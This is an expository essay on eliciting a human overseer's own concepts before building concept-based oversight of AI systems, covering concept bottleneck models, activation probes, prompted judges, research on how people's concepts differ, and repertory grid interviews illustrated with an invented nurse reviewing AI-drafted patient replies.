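# Eliciting an overseer's own concepts before building concept-based oversight

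## What concept-based oversight is and why the overseer's own concepts matter

Concept-based oversight means supervising an AI system through a fixed set of named concepts. The overseer is the person who judges the system's outputs or actions and can accept, correct or stop them. Explanations and alerts are given to the overseer in words such as "reassures beyond the facts" rather than as only a risk score. The permitted names make up the concept vocabulary, and each name has a detector, a component that decides whether the concept applies to a given case. A monitor is the larger system that watches a model's outputs or internal states and raises the alerts.

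Suppose a nurse reviews the replies that an AI model drafts to patients' messages and decides whether to send or hold each one. Software could warn her about a draft using many vocabularies. Someone has to choose one, usually long before she sees her first alert, and that choice determines what she can learn from the software and what she can correct.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the most rigid version of the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In a concept bottleneck model, a function g takes the input x, such as an x-ray or a draft reply, and produces a list of concept values, c = g(x). A second function f takes that list and produces the decision, y = f(c), so x affects the decision only through c. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right final answer, but once trained, the model needs only x.

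Suppose the vocabulary for the nurse has three concepts: "reassures beyond the facts", "contradicts the chart" and "leaves out when to seek help". For one draft, g outputs 0.9, 0.0 and 0.2. Let f be the sum of these values, weighted by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, and suppose the system recommends holding any draft that scores above 0.5. This draft scores 0.54 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.64, so the system recommends holding it. The nurse reads the draft and sees that the reassurance is supported by a normal blood test from that morning. She sets the first value to zero, the score falls to 0.10, and the recommendation changes to send.

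Researchers call that kind of correction an intervention, and it is much of the appeal. In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist notices that what the model took for a bone spur in the knee is an imaging artifact, and changes the model's estimate for that one concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the same structure, with a separate detector that gives a probability for each concept, and limits how many concepts a user may correct per case.

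Requiring a model to base its decisions on concepts need not make it much less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained a model to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, and it had slightly lower error than an ordinary network. They also tested models on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing color as the concepts. Their best concept bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

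The nurse can correct only the values on the list, which is the limit that matters here. If she wants to hold a draft for a reason outside the three concepts, she can overrule the recommendation, but she has no value to edit and the model cannot represent her objection.

### Probes and prompted judges

A bottleneck model has to make its decision from concepts. Most AI systems in use do not work that way, and the other common forms of concept-based oversight attach detectors to an existing model.

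A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and outputs a score for one property. Each word or word fragment has a vector of activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each vector by learned weights, averages the results over the text, and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe for one concept, "high-stakes", on activations from one middle layer of a large language model. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation. They need so little because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report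 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has put probes into the public version of its Gemini model to catch attempts at misuse.

McKenzie and colleagues defined "high-stakes" in one sentence and used a language model, GPT-4o, to generate the training texts. GPT-4o also scored texts from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake, and the researchers dropped everything from 4 to 7 as ambiguous. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it leaves almost no examples of borderline cases, where two careful people might disagree.

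A prompted judge is a language model that is given a case and a written criterion and decides whether the case meets it. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the medical benchmark HealthBench, reproduces typical instructions, which tell the judge to return a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict on the last reply in a conversation. If a criterion has several parts, the reply must meet all of them, but it need not cover every item listed after "such as" or "for example". Changing the concepts a prompted judge uses only requires editing text, whereas a probe for a new concept needs new training examples.

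A written criterion still leaves a good deal to its reader's judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on whether replies met one of 34 written criteria. Physicians looking at the same reply and the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly on borderline replies. Consistent strictness or leniency among physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and the particular physician's reaction to it.

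That remainder could arise because each physician has a steady personal reading of "adequate context" or "appropriate referral" and the readings differ, or because the same physician may judge the same case differently on another day. The HealthBench data cannot distinguish these explanations because each physician judged each case once.

### Where the vocabularies come from

The 112 bird attributes came with a photograph collection. The labels on individual photographs were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. The ten x-ray concepts came from domain experts as a group, since radiologists already use joint space narrowing, bone spurs and similar signs to grade arthritis.

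Later researchers often ask a language model for the list of concepts. They give it the names of the categories, ask which features tell them apart, and train detectors for the features it returns. This takes little effort. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists language models among the usual sources of concepts, along with human experts and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts).

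De Santis and colleagues instead start inside a trained network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they show a language model ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and ask for a name. They treat the name as a hypothesis and have the language model relabel images using it before they train any detector. They argue that concepts fixed in advance may not predict the outcome well, or may be impossible to learn from the data. They add that machines now sometimes draw distinctions that experts lack, and cite work that extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

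Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call concept vocabularies top-down if they are fixed before training and bottom-up if they are discovered. The person who will read the alerts has no part in creating either kind, unless she was on the expert panel. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, argued for collecting data from the person who will receive an explanation and then fitting the explanation to that data. They found that the literature had largely skipped the data collection.

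### Concept, label and definition

What would one collect? A list of the nurse's favorite words would not be enough. Nor would her definitions.

Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a new tablet. The draft reply is correct and polite, but the nurse holds it. She also holds correct replies to two other patients, one about a dressing and one about a missed dose. All three patients had written several times that week, each time about something slightly different, and she has learned that such patients are often worried about something they have not mentioned. When asked why she held the drafts, she says "I'd want to ring this one." She applies the same pattern in case after case, though she has no word for it and may never have noticed it.

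That is a working concept, a distinction a person uses to tell cases apart when deciding, whether or not she has a word for it. A label is the word, and a definition states what the word covers. The definition may come from a textbook, a clinic protocol or the nurse herself. The clinic's software might file her three drafts under "incomplete", a label whose definition mentions missing doses and missing warnings, even though nothing is missing from any of them.

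Psychologists have tested how well a person's definitions match her use of a word. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi had Italian students rate how typical items were of categories such as sports and tools, and separately how important features were to each category. On both tasks, students agreed with their own ratings from two weeks earlier much better than with one another's. But two students with similar views on a category's examples did not tend to have similar views on its features. The correlation was 0.07, no higher than the 0.09 between unrelated categories. If people classified things by the features they considered important, students who agreed on the examples should also have agreed on the features.

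Definitions still have some value. *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization* (Djalal, Hampton and colleagues, 2018) found the same near-zero correlation, then reported a more direct test. Sixteen adults listed the properties of eight categories and afterwards picked out which pictures belonged in each. In about 99% of a thousand random re-pairings, a person's own list predicted her choices better than it predicted other people's. But the properties that only others had listed carried more than twice the weight of her own. Some of that difference is expected, because the others' lists combined the work of fifteen people. Even so, people asked to define a category seem to leave out much of what they use to decide what belongs in it. It would therefore be safer to watch how the nurse handles cases before asking her what she means by her words.

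### How much people differ over ordinary words

The overseer's own concepts matter more if people often attach different concepts to the same word. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how often people who share a word also share the concept. They recruited 1,799 people online in the United States and gave each one a target word, either a common animal or a well-known politician. Someone given "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice.

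People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the pairs, but two people picked at random gave the same answer only about half the time. Random answers to a two-way choice would also match about half the time, but people answering at random would not have repeated their own answers on 88% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement therefore came from steady differences between people, which the HealthBench data could not distinguish from random answering.

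Marti and colleagues then estimated how many versions of each concept people held. Their statistical model groups people whose answers look like noisy copies of one pattern. It favors fewer groups, and they set its noise level from the 88% figure so that ordinary inconsistency isn't counted as a new version. With about a hundred people per word, the model found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. Allowing for versions the sample missed, the researchers estimated ten to thirty or more even for common nouns. The chance that two random people held the same version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

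In a further experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and their answers gave similar estimates. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were split on whether seals are graceful. The evaluative words in an oversight vocabulary, such as "clear", "appropriate" and "overconfident", seem more like "graceful" than "feathered", so people may disagree about when they apply.

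The participants had little idea of this. When the researchers asked them how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they had, their guesses stayed near two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement, even for answers that almost nobody else had given. An overseer and a developer who have agreed on a label may therefore both be wrongly sure that they mean the same thing by it.

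It is unclear how far these findings carry over to a clinic. The questions were repeated within a single session, so the 88% figure shows that answers were steady over minutes, not months. People also don't compare finches with whales as part of their jobs, whereas nurses share training and protocols that may make their concepts more alike. However, Marti and colleagues expect that harder, more marginal items would have revealed more variety, and a reviewer spends her time on marginal items. The exact counts are not reliable because they depend on the questions asked, but it seems well established that there are stable differences in what people mean by the same word.

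The study also gives a reason to be careful with vocabularies that language models list. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) gave the same similarity task to simulated populations built from ten small open models, and none showed as much conceptual variety as people do. Those models are now long out of date, so the result is mainly a reason to check current ones.

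### Accurate, and still not hers

Good performance does not show that a vocabulary is the right one. Tapli and colleagues built image classifiers whose "concepts" were random strings of letters, and others whose concepts were terms from Roman law. Both reached more than 85% accuracy on a set of 100 image categories. If f and g are both plain matrix multiplications, they combine into a single matrix, so the names of the concepts between them make no difference to the answer. Tapli and colleagues fix this by making g nonlinear. Detectors have other faults too, but even if the nurse's clinic had a perfect set, and every draft marked "incomplete" lacked something that the protocol requires, she would still hold the ibuprofen reply for a reason that no alert mentions. She would also send some "incomplete" drafts because the patient already knows the rest.

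A nurse should sometimes learn the clinic's vocabulary, as its manager might argue. Her own concepts may be idiosyncratic or mistaken, and a panel of experts or a network's discovered features may contain useful distinctions that she lacks. But she may learn a label without using it to make decisions, and the manager can't tell whether she uses it without some record of how she decided before. Whether people oversee AI better in their own vocabulary is a separate question that only user studies can settle.

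The case for starting with the overseer therefore depends on whether the concepts she actually uses can be elicited reliably and built into a working detector. Elicitation is reliable if a second session brings out much the same distinctions and few important ones stay hidden. The detector works if it flags the new cases that she would have flagged herself.

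## Choosing the decision and the cases to elicit from

Every method of eliciting concepts needs a question and some cases to ask it about. The fullest advice on both comes from users of the repertory grid. This is a table in which one person rates a set of cases on distinctions they supplied themselves. The psychologist George Kelly published the technique in 1955 for use with therapy clients, but the advice applies just as well to card sorts and interviews. Fransella, Bell and Bannister (2004), in *A Manual for Repertory Grid Technique*, complain that users keep forgetting that a grid raises all the problems of designing an experiment. The cases deserve particular care, because Bell, Vince and Costigan (2002) found that in many sets of grid data the cases contributed more to the variation than the distinctions did.

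### Stating the decision and the purpose

People answer the question they think they were asked. Yorke (1983), in *The Repertory Grid*, describes how Pope set out to follow student teachers' views through a period of teaching practice. She asked them to list what came to mind when they thought about teaching. One student listed chalk, pens, the headmaster and worry, while another listed aims such as widening a child's interests. Pope then had them compare the items on their own lists. Some found this hard, and the distinctions they drew were often very general. In another study, researchers evaluating a diploma in literacy teaching asked teachers to list the regular parts of their job. The teachers gave items such as "duties", "discipline" and "testing and timetables", which had little to do with literacy. The science teachers in Yorke's own study hardly mentioned classroom control, perhaps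 because they thought he was asking about something else.

The setting also affects how people describe their work. Yorke remarks that as a new teacher he would have described science teaching quite differently in the staffroom than when he was about to lose control of a laboratory. Similarly, a nurse might describe ideal replies when she has time and tolerable ones when forty drafts are waiting.

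The investigator should therefore state the decision and the purpose in one sentence and read it to her: "We want to learn what you go by when you decide to send or hold a draft reply on an ordinary shift, so that your alerts can use the same distinctions." If the investigator asked what she thinks of the AI's replies, she might talk about their tone or about AI in general, rather than about how she decides.

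Kelly opposed hiding the purpose from participants, which some investigators might prefer so as not to influence them. Jack Adams-Webber, who studied under him, recalls in Shaw's *Recent Advances in Personal Construct Technology* (1981) that Kelly thought people who knew the question were better able to help answer it. However, a nurse who knows that her answers will become alerts may leave out a hunch that she thinks no software could detect. The investigator can at least tell her to include such hunches.

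A purpose can also be too narrow. Yorke cites a clinical study of a couple with an unsatisfactory sexual relationship, whose grids covered sexual matters but missed a crucial connection with the husband's need for control in his job. If the investigator asks only about medical accuracy, the nurse may never mention the patients she wants to ring.

### Cases of one kind that she knows

The cases should all be of one kind, because a distinction that fits one kind often makes no sense for another. In a chapter of Shaw's collection, Mark Easterby-Smith points out that "honest" can describe most people but hardly describes attending a meeting. The nurse's set should contain only the AI model's draft replies, not other things it writes, such as chart summaries.

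The cases should also be within the overseer's experience. Yorke once completed a grid about teaching that covered himself, two teachers he knew and eleven strangers shown in short video clips. Although he was an experienced teacher trainer, he found himself telling the strangers apart by their looks and manner. Two of them bored him so much that he lost track of what they were doing.

Yorke later tested whether the type of case affects how stable a person's ratings are. Seventeen teachers completed 20 grids about pupils they taught, specific teaching situations they had been in, or general aspects of teaching, and rated the same cases again a week later. Ratings of pupils were significantly more stable than ratings of situations. But specific situations did no better than general descriptions, so taking a case from the person's own past isn't enough to make ratings more stable. The study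 was small, and the teachers also used different distinctions for pupils than for situations. One plausible reason for the result is that a remembered situation is vague, and different parts of it may come to mind each time. A draft reply has an advantage here because the nurse can read exactly the same text both times.

The set also needs drafts she would clearly send, drafts she would clearly hold, borderline ones, and some on which her decision turned out to be a mistake. Suppose she handled 1,200 drafts in two months and held 150 of them. Ten drafts picked at random would include no held draft about a quarter of the time. Borderline drafts matter because they force her to use finer distinctions, and because physicians judging AI replies disagreed most on borderline cases. Past errors may show what she overlooks or worries about needlessly.

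Easterby-Smith warns that pairing an obviously good case with an obviously bad one steers people toward distinctions about quality. Yorke adds that there may be several ways to be good. For example, a strict, traditional teacher and one who lets pupils investigate for themselves may both be effective. If the set has room for only one of them, the distinctions people draw will depend on which is chosen. So the clear accepts should differ from one another, and the investigator should shuffle the drafts and leave the decisions off them.

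### Range of convenience

A concept applies only to some cases, which Kelly called its range of convenience. Fransella and colleagues give the example that furniture can be antique or modern and a number can be prime or not, but it is odd to ask whether a number is antique. "Reassures beyond the facts" applies to drafts that say something about how ill the patient might be, but not to a draft about where to park.

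Kelly's rule was that every distinction in a grid must apply to every case. Fransella and colleagues give the example of a man who thinks of only women as attractive or unattractive. When he has to sort everyone he knows, he puts all the men under "unattractive". Any relationship then calculated between attractiveness and his other distinctions will be misleading.

Rating scales do not solve this. Yorke found that researchers tended to use the midpoint for cases that did not fit the scale, and some recommended doing so. A middle rating could then mean "somewhat" or "this question makes no sense here". The simplest fix is a "does not apply" option, which Yorke gave his own teachers. The same ambiguity can reappear in a finished detector, where a score of 0.0 for "contradicts the chart" might mean that the draft agrees with the chart or that the chart contains nothing on the subject. It is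 easier to record which drafts a concept applies to during elicitation than to work it out afterwards.

For the nurse, the investigator can drop drafts about parking and appointments and keep those about symptoms, medicines, wounds and tests. Following Kelly's rule much further would be a mistake. A concept about allergies applies to few drafts but may be one of her most important, so it is worth keeping even if it leaves some blanks in the table.

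### Features that never vary

People don't mention what all the cases have in common. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) quotes the psychologist Amos Tversky's example that "real" is useless for classifying actual animals but becomes useful once the set includes a mermaid or a phoenix.

Changing a single case can change the distinction people use. Evers and Lakens asked students to divide four drawn faces into two groups. One face was neutral, one frowned and one smiled. When the fourth face was a second smiling one, 81 of 99 students put the two smiling faces together, which left the neutral face with the frowning one. In Tversky's original study, when the fourth face was a second frowning one, most people put the neutral face with the smiling one. Tversky also believed that such groupings change how similar the faces seem. Evers and Lakens found no sign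 of that once they had ruled out a simpler explanation, so the evidence for it is poor. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt do report another effect on similarity judgments, which they explain by features becoming more or less prominent depending on the objects displayed. The evidence for the effect on sorting is good, and that effect is enough to cause trouble for elicitation.

If every draft in the nurse's set answers a patient who has written only once that week, she will have no occasion to say "I'd want to ring this one." The same will happen if the set includes patients who write often but the investigator shows her only the latest message. She should see the chart and the earlier messages, as she does at work.

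The investigator can't deliberately vary a feature before knowing that it matters. In *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique*, Baum (2020) suggests asking the person for further cases that differ from those supplied, or adding placeholders such as "ideal" and "worst". In his study of what makes network diagrams readable, he had participants draw a "very simple" or "very complex" diagram and added it to the set. Similarly, the nurse could write a reply she would be delighted to send.

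Another check is to repeat the elicitation with different cases. Baum interviewed three groups of ten students, and each group saw its own 12 diagrams. Between them, the groups used 24 previously published properties to tell diagrams apart, and 23 of these came up in all three groups. This is encouraging, but each list pooled ten people, and on average only about half of the participants used any given property. One nurse with ten drafts has no colleagues to supply the properties she misses. The diagrams were also all generated at random by the same procedure.

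### Who should pick the cases

If the investigator picks the cases, several overseers can judge the same set and the investigator can compare their answers. But the set then reflects the investigator's view of the problem and may include things the overseers rarely deal with. Yorke chose his list of teaching activities from experience and a pilot study, and still found that very few of his teachers used "outside visits" or "science club". Science-Education-Research's *Educational Research Methods* recommends first showing the person each supplied card and removing any she does not connect with the topic.

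If the nurse picks the drafts, they will be relevant to her, but she will pick the ones she remembers. Her list might be mostly alarming drafts from last week. Yorke lists memory lapses, selective attention and fixation on one part of the topic among the risks. *Element selection*, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, adds that people may deliberately leave out what they dislike or consider unimportant.

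Kelly's compromise was to supply descriptions and let the person name a case that fits each one. The equivalent for the nurse would be "a draft you held without being quite sure why" or "a draft you sent and then worried about". Yorke also finds it acceptable to supply a core of cases and let the person add her own.

Combining sampling with prompts seems best for oversight, because a reviewer's past decisions are usually on record. Yorke notes that researchers can rarely define the whole population of cases, and so can't draw a random sample from it. But the clinic's software keeps every draft, so the investigator can sample from that log and then prompt the nurse for cases that a search would miss. The ibuprofen reply is one such case, because it appears in the files as a correct answer to a simple question and only the nurse would think of it as a problem.

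The investigator needs to know something about the work before choosing the decision and the cases. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* advises a relatively extensive interview before a clinical grid, partly for this reason. An hour beside the nurse as she reviews drafts would serve the same purpose.

### The ten replies

Easterby-Smith recommends at least six or seven cases, because computer analysis of fewer is easily distorted, and finds that twelve are normally enough outside clinical work. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology suggests about nine, which typically take one to two hours. Ten is a reasonable number for the nurse. She, her clinic and all the drafts below are invented.

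| Reply | Patient's question and AI model's draft | Her decision | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | How long to keep stitches dry; the draft gives the usual advice | Send | Clear accept |
| R2 | Whether a routine blood test can wait a week; the draft says yes, and the chart supports this | Send | Clear accept |
| R3 | New, severe headaches; the draft says they are nothing to worry about | Hold | Clear reject |
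| R4 | Whether to take leftover amoxicillin; the draft says yes, but the chart records a penicillin allergy | Hold | Clear reject |
| R5 | Whether ibuprofen is safe with a new tablet; the draft is correct, and this is the patient's fourth message that week | Hold | Borderline |
| R6 | A missed dose; the draft is correct, and this is the patient's third message that week | Hold | Borderline |
| R7 | A missed dose; the draft is correct, and this is the patient's first message in a year | Send | Comparison with R6 |
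| R8 | Tiredness; the draft is reassuring, and a blood test that morning was normal | Send | Borderline |
| R9 | A child's fever; the draft gives the right dose of medicine but leaves out when to seek help | Send | Past error: the child needed urgent care that night |
| R10 | How to use an inhaler; the draft leaves out when to seek help, but the patient has a written plan that covers it | Hold | Past error: the patient waited two days for no benefit |

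The decisions are ones she made at work. The investigator asked for drafts she had held without being sure why, and she supplied R5 and R6. The investigator then searched the log for R7. The investigator does not mention what happened after R9 and R10 until the session is over, because the overseer might otherwise explain the outcome instead of her decision.

### Cases to set aside

A distinction can easily fit ten decisions by chance. Suppose someone invented twenty meaningless distinctions and decided by coin toss which end of each one applied to each draft. There is about a 90% chance that at least one would match the nurse's decisions, or their exact reverse, on eight or more of the ten drafts. An investigator who tries many concepts on R1 to R10 and keeps those that fit will keep some that fit by luck. The investigator can detect these only by testing the concepts on drafts that played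 no part in choosing or wording them.

The investigator should set these drafts aside before the first session. A second session, some weeks later, adds ten more, R11 to R20, with a similar mix of decisions and difficulty. Repeating R1 to R10 in that session tests whether the nurse answers the same way, and the new drafts test whether her concepts depended on the ones she saw first.

Testing the finished detectors requires a much larger set. Two hundred drafts taken at random from the log would include about 25 that she held. If the detectors flagged 20 of those 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. That is enough to recognize a poor set of detectors, but not to choose between two decent ones. A concept that applies to one draft in forty would appear in only about five of the 200. For rare concepts, the investigator should find extra examples, perhaps 30 of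 each, and report those results separately, because the added drafts don't reflect the mix she sees at work. The rest of the log can supply training examples.

All of one patient's messages should go into the same set, because otherwise a detector could do well on the test by recognizing a patient from training. The send and hold decisions for the held-out drafts should also be made before the first session, because elicitation can change how people think about their work. Some of Yorke's science teachers told him that completing a grid had made them think in new ways about what they were doing.

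## Repertory grids

Kelly designed the repertory grid to go with his theory of personality, personal construct theory. He thought people behave rather like scientists, always trying to anticipate what will happen next by noticing what recurs. To notice a recurrence, a person has to see some events as alike and as different from others, and Kelly called each such distinction a construct. Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues (1993), in *Beyond the Repertory Grid*, stress his view that people can interpret any event in many ways, some of which predict better than others. Kelly also claimed that every construct has exactly two contrasting poles. Yorke disputes this at length, but the method does not depend on Kelly's claim. The investigator only has to believe that the nurse tells replies apart in some regular ways, and that comparing replies will reveal some of them.

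### The procedure

Suppose the investigator has the ten replies ready, each with the patient's chart and earlier messages. A session then goes as follows.

1. Show the nurse three replies, which grid users call a triad. Start with R5, R6 and R7.
2. Ask in what way two of them are alike and different from the third, when she is deciding whether to send or hold. She puts R5 and R6 together: "I'd want to ring these two."
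3. Ask what R7 is like, by contrast. "The written answer is enough." Write down both poles in her words.
4. Have her rate all ten replies on that construct, from 1 ("I'd want to ring this one") to 5 ("the written answer is enough").
5. Show her three other replies and ask for a distinction she hasn't given yet.
6. Stop when she has no more to give, or when time or patience runs out.

People often revise their ratings once they see them together. *FOCUS on education* (Shaw and Thomas, 1978) prints a session with PEGASUS, a program that elicited grids through typed questions. A user named Arthur, comparing ways of learning, had separated tutorials and seminars from lectures as "involvement" versus "remoteness". At first he rated each of his six cases 1 or 5. The program listed the cases in order of rating and let him change the ratings. After two rounds of changes they were spread across the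 scale from 1 to 5, so he had worked out part of the construct while using it. An investigator without a computer can lay the replies along a table in order of rating and ask the nurse whether any looks out of place.

### Three cases or two

Kelly used three cases because that is the smallest number that can show a likeness and a contrast together. Bradshaw and colleagues, who built software for interviewing experts, add a practical reason. Experts can easily list terms that describe their field, but many of the terms don't help to tell cases apart. Comparing three cases keeps the expert to distinctions that help. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a physician who diagnosed problems with the movement of the heart wall and did not mention the key sign, which he called a "blue finger", until he completed a grid. They also find that distinctions drawn between only two cases tend to fit few others.

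But some people find triads hard. Yorke reports that Fjeld and Landfield's clients often could not say how two acquaintances were alike, although they could easily say how two differed. When he gave triads to people working alone in a group, he sometimes did not learn they were struggling until he collected the forms. Pairs did not seem to cause this trouble. Researchers studying tastes also switched to pairs, because people could not keep three tastes in mind and their palates tired. Three draft replies with three charts may be similarly hard to keep in mind. It seems sensible to start the nurse on triads and switch to pairs if she gets stuck.

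Ten replies make 120 possible triads, so the investigator has to choose among them. Random choice avoids bias but may show one reply five times and another not at all, so Yorke prefers a design that shows each case equally often. He also found that people get stuck on some triads, and that a completely new one usually helps them continue. An experiment by Bender with 60 social workers also supports changing the cases, since triads that kept two cases from the previous triad tended to produce less important constructs. The effect was small, however, and Bender measured importance by how closely a construct was related to the main pattern in the ratings, which is questionable.

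### The difference or the opposite

To elicit the second pole, the investigator can ask either how the third case differs or what the opposite is of the feature the first two share. Epting and colleagues compared these methods in 1971, in an experiment that Yorke describes. Forty-three students each supplied twelve constructs, with 20 students using the "opposite" method and 23 using the "difference" method. Five days later, each student considered the two poles of each construct separately, assigning half of the same 22 cases to each. If two poles are true opposites, a case assigned to one should not be assigned to the other. The researchers counted a construct as two-ended if the student assigned at most 6 of the 22 cases to both poles or to neither. Of the "opposite" constructs, 73% met this standard, compared with 57% of the "difference" constructs.

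Asking for the opposite therefore gives a better rating scale, but it can give less information. Suppose a manager comparing three colleagues calls two of them ambitious. If the investigator asks for the opposite of ambitious, the manager says "unambitious", which adds nothing. If the investigator asks how the third colleague differs, she says he "does not trample on colleagues". Pairing that answer with "ambitious" makes an awkward scale, because an unambitious person could still trample on people, but it shows the investigator what bothers her about ambition.

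Karapanos and Martens (2008), in *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique*, sort constructs into three kinds. Some negate a word (practical–impractical), some use an ordinary opposite (professional–amateurish), and some join two different qualities (easy–powerful). In their study of early product concepts, 67% of constructs were negations and 16% joined different qualities. In a study by Hassenzahl and Wessler, where people used working prototypes, 35% were negations and 39% joined different qualities. The two studies also gave different instructions, so the prototypes may not explain the gap. Karapanos and Martens recommend looking for constructs that join different qualities when the aim is insight and avoiding them when the aim is measurement.

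The investigator wants both from the nurse, and can get them by asking first for the difference and then for the opposite. If she contrasts "I'd want to ring this one" with "polite", the investigator should keep "polite" as a clue to a second construct and ask what a reply would be like if she didn't want to ring.

### The rating scale

Kelly had people assign every case to one pole or the other. Yorke points out that this hides any difficulty they had in choosing, and imagines someone having to classify sweet and sour pork as either sweet or sour. In *RepGrid Manual*, the guide to a current program, Gaines and Shaw (2021) note that a three-point scale adds a neutral option, but that people often prefer the finer steps of five, seven or nine points. Five points are probably enough for ten replies.

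More points on a rating scale don't guarantee finer judgments. Yorke saw some people use only the ends of the scale to finish quickly, although researchers often take extreme ratings as a sign that a construct matters to the person. The program has one option for cases that a construct doesn't fit and another for "unknown", which the nurse needs when an incomplete chart keeps her from judging whether a medicine is safe.

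### When to stop

Grid users commonly collect between 10 and 25 constructs. Hunt suggested that 40 sorts would bring out virtually all of anyone's constructs. His figure seems to allow for repeated constructs, so Yorke treats it as an upper bound. The people Yorke interviewed usually stopped producing new constructs after 10 to 20, but what they said during and after the session suggested they had more.

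Running out of constructs is weak evidence that a person has named all the important ones. The science teachers Yorke studied were in a probationary year, when they could lose their posts if they lost control of a class, yet only two of their 27 grids contained a construct about discipline. One of those two came from a teacher who could hear a noisy class next door. At the end of the year he completed another grid in a quiet room and didn't mention discipline, although he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment. He later told Yorke that he had serious discipline problems.

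Bell and Keen proposed that the investigator calculate the average correlation between the cases' ratings after each new construct, and stop when it levels off. Yorke objects that it will level off whatever the person says, because adding a thirteenth row of ratings to twelve others can't change the average much. In his 27 grids, the most important construct came from the first third of the list 8 times, the middle third 12 times and the last third 16 times, counting ties. But across the whole list, the order in which constructs appeared had almost no relation to their importance (a median correlation of 0.05), so a late construct is about as likely to matter as an early one.

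With the nurse, one workable rule is to stop once three fresh triads in a row bring out nothing new. The investigator can then put the cards away and ask whether anything mattered to her that they haven't written down.

### A small grid

The table shows part of an invented grid, with four of the nurse's constructs and six of her replies. She held R3, R5 and R6 and sent the rest.

| Construct | Pole rated 1 | R3 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8 | R9 | Pole rated 5 |
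|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | I'd want to ring this one | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | The written answer is enough |
| Repeat | Patient keeps coming back | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | One-off question |
| Reassurance | Sticks to what we know | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Reassures beyond the facts |
| Urgency | Can wait | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Can't wait |

A match score measures how similarly she uses two constructs. For each reply, take the difference between its two ratings, ignoring the sign, and add the differences up to get D. With n replies and a scale of k points, the largest possible total is n(k − 1), and the score is

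match = 100 − 200 × D / (n(k − 1)).

Identical ratings score 100, and ratings at opposite ends of the scale every time score −100. For "ring" and "repeat", the differences are 3, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so D = 4 and the score is 100 − 800/24, or about 67. The formula reproduces the scores that Shaw and Thomas print for a grid about ten books. For example, two constructs in that grid differ by a total of 7 points, so their score is 100 − 1,400/40 = 65.

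The direction of a scale is arbitrary, since "can wait" could just as well have been the pole rated 5. As written, "ring" and "urgency" differ by 17 points and score −42, which looks like a conflict. Reversing "urgency" turns each rating r into 6 − r, so the row becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4. The total difference falls to 5 and the score rises to 58, which suggests that the nurse tends to want to ring about the messages that can't wait. A program therefore has to compare each pair of constructs twice, once as written and once with one scale reversed.

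The score went from −42 to 58 rather than to 42 because a rating of 3 stays at 3 when the scale is reversed. The two scores are exact opposites only if, for every reply, at least one of the two ratings is at an end of the scale. If the nurse rated every reply 3 on both constructs, the constructs would score 100 in either direction. Shaw and Gaines (1993), in *On the Relationship between Repertory Grid and Term Subsumption Knowledge Structures*, also note that reversing a construct changes the distance. They call the measure a "city block" distance because it adds up separate steps, like a walk along a street grid.

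Replies can be compared in the same way by looking down the columns. Reversing a reply makes no sense, so the scores run from 0 to 100. In the formula, 100 × D replaces 200 × D, and n is now the number of constructs. R6 and R7 are both correct answers about a missed dose, but they match at only 50. R7 and R9 match at 94, although R9 is the fever reply that she was wrong to send, and none of these four constructs would have helped her catch that mistake.

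### Clusters and components

Cluster analysis groups similar rows and columns. Shaw and Thomas's FOCUS program joins the two best-matched constructs, then the next best, and reverses rows where this improves the match. In the nurse's grid it would join "ring" and "repeat" at 67, add "urgency" (reversed) at 58, and add "reassurance" (reversed) at 42. Among the replies, R7, R8 and R9 form one group and R5 and R6 another, while R3 joins no group until the score drops to 50. The program then prints the original ratings in the new order, so the nurse can see why two replies are next to each other. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *FOCUS* notes that the method tends to produce straggly clusters, because an item can join by resembling just one member. This is useful for reordering a grid because it places the most similar items side by side.

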